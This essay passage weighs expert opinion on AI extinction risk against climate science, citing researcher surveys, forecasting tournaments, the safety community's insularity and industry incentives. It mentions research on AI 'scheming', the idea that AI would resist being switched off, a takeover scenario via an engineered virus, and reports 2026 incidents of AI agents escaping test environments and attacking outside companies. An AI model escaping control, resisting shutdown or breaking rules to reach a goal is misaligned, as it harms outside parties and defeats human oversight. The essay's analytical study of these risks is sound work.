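$$S \times \log_2\!\left(\frac{425}{280}\right) \approx 0.60\,S.$$

With a sensitivity of 1.8°C, this warming comes to about 1.1°C, and with 4°C, to about 2.4°C. The oceans delay part of it, while methane and other gases add to it. The planet has warmed by roughly 1.4°C so far. Someone who accepts the low estimate can therefore still think humans caused most of the warming so far, but would expect much less future warming than someone who accepts the high one.

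An outsider should trust regional projections less than projections of global warming. Models differ on whether parts of West Africa will become wetter or drier. Most of them also projected that the eastern tropical Pacific would warm over recent decades, but much of it cooled slightly, and temperatures there affect rainfall across the Americas. A minister planning a new dam can rely on climate scientists when they tell her that continued emissions will warm the planet further, but if they project how much more rain will fall in her valley, she should ask how many models give similar results and how well those models reproduce past rainfall there.

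## AI safety judged by the same tests

AI safety is the study of how to stop AI systems from doing harm. Its best-known claim is that systems much more capable than people could kill everyone or leave humanity permanently powerless, and that this is likely enough to be one of the world's most urgent problems. Climate scientists can check their central claim against a century of measurements, but nobody can measure what a future AI system will do. Outsiders therefore have to rely more on the experts, and it isn't obvious who the experts are.

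Machine-learning researchers build AI systems, but many have never studied how one might escape human control. Safety researchers have studied this, but many chose the subject because they were already worried. Superforecasters have excelled at estimating probabilities in forecasting tournaments but may know little about AI. The choice between these groups matters because their answers differ.

### Machine-learning researchers

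AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed authors from leading AI conferences and journals four times since 2016. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026, presents the latest survey, from December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 people and about 10% replied.

The researchers estimated the probability that future AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 10% and their mean was 18.3%. In 2023, the median answer to the same question was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The median doubled, but people tend to answer in round numbers, so a small change in opinion can move it from 5% to 10%. The mean rose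 by only about two points.

Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, notes that the 25th percentile of the answers was 1% and the 75th was 25%. He concludes that the field has no consensus for outsiders to trust. He is right that there is no consensus on the size of the risk. If every answer had referred to extinction, 1% would mean 83 million expected deaths and 25% about 2 billion. But about three-quarters of the researchers put the chance at 1% or more, so most of them accept that the hazard is real.

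They don't agree on what to do about it. Portfolio reports that 72% wanted more research on AI safety, but when AI Impacts asked which pace of development would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one.

The answers also depend heavily on wording. The researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked instead about machines being able to take over every occupation, the 50% date was 2098. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. The 56-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view.

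Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the 2023 survey. A common worry is that alarmed researchers are more likely to reply. In 2024, 51% of those who answered put the risk at 10% or more. If the true share among everyone invited was only 30%, worried researchers were about 2.4 times as likely to reply as the others. That would be a large bias, but nobody can rule it out when only 10% of those invited replied.

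AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives several reasons to doubt that the bias was so large. The invitation didn't mention risk, and about 95% of people who started the 2023 survey finished it. Only about 10% of respondents were particularly interested in the effects of smarter-than-human machines. Those who had thought about the subject a little or hardly at all gave a median of 5%, the same as everyone else.

This last finding is a good reply to the charge of bias, but it weakens the survey as evidence about the risk. If people who can barely remember thinking about a question give the same answer as the rest, the answer probably doesn't come from expertise. The researchers are then like the dentists who recommend sugarless gum without having read a study of it. AI Impacts makes the modest claim that the numbers disprove the idea that nobody who works in AI is worried.

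Other surveys seem to show less concern about the risk. In one of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk when asked an open question about their main worry. Its response rate was 4%, so the same weakness is more severe. The two results are also compatible, since a person can think there is a 10% chance of extinction and still worry more about disinformation this year.

### Tools and agents

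*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey sent to 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at one large conference, of whom 111 answered. About 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. At least 20% must therefore have agreed with both statements, which means they accept the hazard but dispute its size.

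Field found two clusters of opinion. Some respondents thought of future AI as a tool without goals of its own, which people could switch off if it misbehaved. Others thought of it as an agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself. The people least familiar with safety research were also the least concerned. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard of it. This is the idea that a system with almost any goal will seek resources and resist being switched off, because both help it reach the goal.

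Field suggests that explaining such concepts better would help. This assumes that learning about them makes people worry, but people who already worry may read more about them. An outsider would have to follow the same people over time to tell which explanation is right. His sample includes only about ten safety researchers, most from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge.

Field's respondents answered the same questions, but the estimates that reached newspapers in September 2026 are harder to compare. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic with a warning that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a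 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, put it at about 50%. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put the chance at 70% within three years if nobody regulates AI or coordinates a slowdown.

These people volunteered to speak, or others picked them. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that the non-profit Palisade Research published interviews with twelve current and former staff of AI companies and admitted finding them through its own contacts. Selection can greatly affect the results. When organisers of a public event at Harvard about AI and extinction asked their audience a version of the AI Impacts question, the median answer before the event was around 50%.

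### What counts as a catastrophe

Miller's requirement that experts mean the same thing is hard to meet in this field. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds and gave 18 of them more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. But a catastrophe could mean either more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. A single bad hurricane can cost $100 billion, so the result gives little information about the chance of mass death.

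The term "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) causes similar trouble. When the news site Cybernews defined it for 103 researchers and polled them, 22% said AGI already exists, while more than half said reaching it requires a fundamental breakthrough (Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*).

Even professional forecasters have trouble reporting expert opinion accurately. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduced the Forecasting Research Institute's regular survey of computer scientists, economists and others. *Introducing LEAP*, a summary of the first results, reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of very rapid AI progress by 2030. A reader objected that the institute had misreported the answers. The question had asked what share of the panel would eventually say that progress had been rapid. An expert who answered 23% could be almost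 certain that most of the panel would say it hadn't been.

### The persuasion tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the same institute ran from June to October 2022, was the best attempt to find out whether experts and forecasters could settle their differences. Ezra Karger, Josh Rosenberg, Philip Tetlock and others described it in a report the following year. The participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on subjects such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war. They made forecasts alone, then in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, and then in mixed teams. They could win money for accurate forecasts and for persuasive arguments.

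The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years. They counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people survived. These were the median estimates of the chance of each by 2100:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts on the subject |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | 2.1% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
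| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |

In the tournament, the experts' estimate of the risk of human extinction from AI was about eight times the superforecasters'. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports the result as "near 3 per cent", without mentioning the superforecasters.

Four months of argument hardly changed anyone's mind. If the two groups had been honest reasoners who differed only in their information, sharing it should have brought them closer. Some participants may not have read each other's arguments carefully. Each group also had a reason to discount the other. The superforecasters could say that people worried about extinction choose to study it. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of effective altruists, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruism is a movement that looks for the best ways to do good, and many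 of its members regard AI as a leading threat. The experts could answer that a talent for predicting elections doesn't help much with an unprecedented technology.

In 2023 the institute tried again with 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who weren't. They spent eight weeks reading, interviewing experts and debating. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. Both groups thought that AI more capable than people would probably arrive by 2100. For a broader set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the median was 40% in the worried group and 30% among the sceptics. So the sceptics also saw serious long-term risks from AI, but they expected the world to change more slowly and people to have time to respond.

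### Scoring the tournament

In 2025 the institute scored the tournament's short-term forecasts. Participants had estimated how well AI would do by mid-2025 on three standard tests, and whether it would by then have performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for the best school-age mathematicians. AI did much better than most of them had expected. These are the probabilities they had given to what actually happened:

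| Result | Superforecasters | Experts on AI |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts had given the Olympiad result about 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters had. Multiplying the ratios for all four results gives about 65, but the combined evidence is much weaker than that because all four depended on how fast AI was improving in general. Still, an outsider should now trust the experts more about the speed of AI progress, though they underestimated it too.

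The scores are much weaker evidence of who was right about extinction. The two groups were about equally accurate across all subjects, and participants who did well on the short-term questions were no more or less worried about the long term than those who did badly. Better forecasts of AI progress probably wouldn't settle the matter, because both sides of the 2023 debate already expected very capable AI this century.

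Positions on the speed of progress have since changed. In spring 2026 the institute asked its panel when AI would complete software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, with an 80% success rate. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median superforecaster said 2028 and the median expert 2030. If AGI, under a demanding definition, arrives before 2100, the superforecasters expected it in 2047 and the experts in 2050. Outsiders will soon be able to check some of the panel's other answers, such as its forecasts for the end of 2026.

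### A small community

The people most worried about AI know each other unusually well. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes researchers concentrated in London and the San Francisco Bay Area who often work, live and socialise together. Many trace their interest to the author Eliezer Yudkowsky. Much of their money comes from donors close to effective altruism, above all Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which since January 2024 has given more than $205 million for work on advanced AI. Some of these donors also fund the programmes that train new researchers.

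In a 2024 article, *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues studied this community's web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. They argue that these activities reinforce each other. Someone who reads the forums gets career advice from people who share their concerns, trains on a programme that the same donors fund, and then writes for the forums. Ahmed and her colleagues think that moral conviction and claims to knowledge have merged in the process.

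Researchers in every discipline train their own successors, so this description would partly fit chemistry too. But a chemist who is wrong usually finds out when the reaction fails. A community that studies an event nobody has seen gets fewer such corrections, so it depends more on outside critics.

AI safety seems to get little outside criticism through joint work. Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller analysed 6,442 papers on AI safety and on AI ethics, a neighbouring field that studies harms such as discrimination. More than 80% of collaborations stayed within one field, and about 5% of the papers accounted for over 85% of the links between the two. If the fields were the same size and researchers chose co-authors at random, half of the collaborations would cross between them. Researchers don't choose that way, and most neighbouring disciplines would also look divided. But the result means that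 the people best placed to question safety researchers' assumptions seldom write papers with them.

Because AI safety researchers share so many influences, the field may contain far fewer independent opinions than researchers. An outsider who hears that "hundreds of safety researchers" fear extinction should ask how many of them reached that conclusion independently.

### Lessons from apes

*Lessons from a Chimp*, a 2025 paper by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, criticised the field's studies of "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues goals its developers didn't intend. It compared them with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes.

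The psychologist Herbert Terrace hoped to show that a chimpanzee named Nim could form sentences in sign language. When he studied the videos, he saw that Nim was mostly copying signs his teachers had just made. Summerfield's group thinks research on scheming risks the same faults: treating a system as if it had human motives, relying on striking anecdotes, and lacking a clear theory to test. In a passage that Transformer quotes, they add that a small set of overlapping authors wrote most of the papers, and that concerned researchers may be prone to over-interpret what they see.

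Anecdotes can mislead. Suppose a model does something alarming in 1% of scenarios, and a laboratory tries 200. It will get about two alarming transcripts. A reader who sees only those two can't tell how often the model misbehaves, or whether it would have written the same thing when deception had no benefit. Researchers can fix this by publishing all 200 results and running a comparison that removes any benefit from deception.

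Summerfield's group criticizes particular studies but takes the risk itself seriously. The criticism also came from inside the field, from a government body that studies dangerous AI. Terrace likewise exposed the ape researchers' mistake from inside their field when he published his reversal in 1979, about six years after his project began. A field that produces such critics is more trustworthy than lead research was in 1950.

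### The case for moving fast

Safety researchers often say that ordinary scientific procedure is too slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told the publication Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which he compared to three years in other fields. Peer review in machine learning is also often poor, and some overworked reviewers pass the job to a chatbot. Researchers can get detailed criticism within days on LessWrong and its more selective offshoot, the Alignment Forum.

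This is a good argument for informal review, since a quick objection from a competent reader is more useful than a late one from a careless referee. But the people who respond quickly are mostly members of the same community. To join the Alignment Forum, a newcomer must earn existing members' trust, and working on alignment professionally isn't enough. This conflicts with Longino's norm that only ability and relevant expertise should decide who takes part. David Krueger, an academic who works on AI safety, has written that some established researchers regard LessWrong's users as confident and ignorant, so they may never read the good work there.

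Moving fast risks the failure that Zollman modelled, in which a small group shares a few misleading results and agrees too early. A researcher who expects superhuman AI within two years may accept that risk, just as a doctor may treat a patient before the test results arrive. That is sensible for someone who has to act, but it doesn't make the resulting agreement better evidence for outsiders.

The community has sometimes paid people to disagree with it. In 2023 Open Philanthropy awarded $225,000 in prizes for essays that might change its mind about AI, and several winners argued that the risk was lower than many in the community thought. Open Philanthropy's own employees chose the winners, but an organisation that wanted only agreement would be unlikely to run such a contest.

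### Concern outside the community

The strongest reply to the charge of insularity is that people outside the community have become more worried. In 2016, 47% of machine-learning researchers wanted to give AI safety more priority. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reported that 68% did, and in the latest AI Impacts survey 72% wanted more safety research. These surveys used a broad definition of safety that included making systems reliable, so a researcher could want more safety research without fearing extinction.

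Some prominent researchers who came to worry about AI risk had little to do with the original AI safety community. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio helped create modern machine learning and began to warn about extinction only after they saw how quickly the technology was improving, so they didn't choose their field out of fear. But Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with them, puts the risk at effectively zero. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes both kinds of view.

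Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects that warnings of extinction aren't scientific because nobody can prove or disprove them. Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* quotes her comparing such claims to religious arguments. Irving concedes part of this in his title, since he expects the most important answers to come too late.

But the warning is a chain of claims, and people can test some of them now. For AI to cause extinction by accident, it would have to become more capable than people, pursue goals that nobody intended, defeat attempts to stop it, and then be able to kill everyone. Suppose a worried researcher gives these steps probabilities of 90%, 50%, 40% and 50%, each assuming the ones before. Then the risk is

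$$0.9 \times 0.5 \times 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.09,$$

or 9%. A sceptic who accepts the first number but gives the others 20%, 10% and 10% gets 0.18%, which is 50 times lower.

The evidence for the first step is now strong, and people who doubted it have repeatedly had to revise their forecasts. In 2026, AI agents broke out of test environments and attacked outside companies. These incidents support the claims that such systems will break rules to reach a goal and can work together to do it. They don't show that the systems would seek power over people or could kill everyone.

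The last step in the argument has hardly any evidence behind it. One common scenario involves an engineered virus, and Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project finds it easy to imagine a clever system tricking somebody into making one. Eric Xing, a machine-learning professor who also has a doctorate in microbiology, thinks such a virus would probably fail, because its makers would have to get the sequence, temperature and order of every step right. Xing knows more about viruses than most AI researchers, but neither man can say what a system far more capable than a microbiologist could do, so an outsider shouldn't assume that anyone's expertise settles this step.

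### Who gains from alarm

When the Ethyl Corporation paid for research on lead, it clearly wanted lead to be found safe. AI companies have reasons to want their products found safe, but also reasons to want them found dangerous. A company that calls its product dangerous also tells investors that the product is powerful, and may bring about rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Transformer accuses company leaders of warning about catastrophe and then presenting themselves as the responsible people who must build the technology first.

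The same companies also profit from reassuring people, because they would lose sales if customers and governments were frightened. A former employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff at OpenAI searched papers for anything unflattering, and that this affected which projects people were willing to start. Another former researcher there said that claims about the benefits of AI had to meet a much lower standard than claims about its dangers. If that is typical, these companies' published research understates the risk even while their chief executives publicize it.

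Outsiders can't correct for a bias when they don't know its direction. But they can give less weight to company statements, whether alarming or soothing, and more to people who speak against their own interests. Coxon gave up his job to issue his warning, though it may have brought him attention. According to SMARTmania, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told Palisade's interviewers that viewers should be suspicious of her because the company pays her.

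Donors have a stake as well. A safety organisation would lose its purpose if the danger turned out to be small, and its main funder already believes that the danger is serious. AI Impacts answers that it has no need to please anyone because money for its surveys has been easy to find. But money would also be easy to find if its results had always pleased its funders. Transformer's criticism is somewhat more credible because Coefficient Giving is its own main funder. Hanania doubts that there is a consensus to trust, and his article carried an advertisement from its sponsor, the AI company Mechanize.

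The table below compares climate science and AI safety on their best-known claims: that people have caused most of the recent warming, and that AI has a substantial chance of ending or permanently crippling humanity.

| Test | Climate science | AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Many papers rely on a few studies of the cause, but separate teams and instruments support it | Many researchers share training, donors and early influences |
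| Consilience | Measurements of the air, oceans, stratosphere and sun could have disagreed and didn't | Arguments and laboratory tests point the same way, but often come from the same people, and none tests extinction |
| Diversity | Many countries and disciplines, including former doubters and oil-company scientists | Concern has spread to leading academics, but the core community is small and concentrated in a few cities |
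| Incentives | Rich industries would have gained from the opposite answer | Companies gain from both alarm and reassurance, and the main donors were already worried |
| Track record | Most old projections of warming were accurate | Experts foresaw AI progress better than superforecasters but still underestimated it, and nobody can score forecasts of extinction |
| Openness to criticism | Answers critics in detail, with some lapses | Debates quickly and has paid for criticism, but mostly on its own forums, while companies vet their staff's papers |
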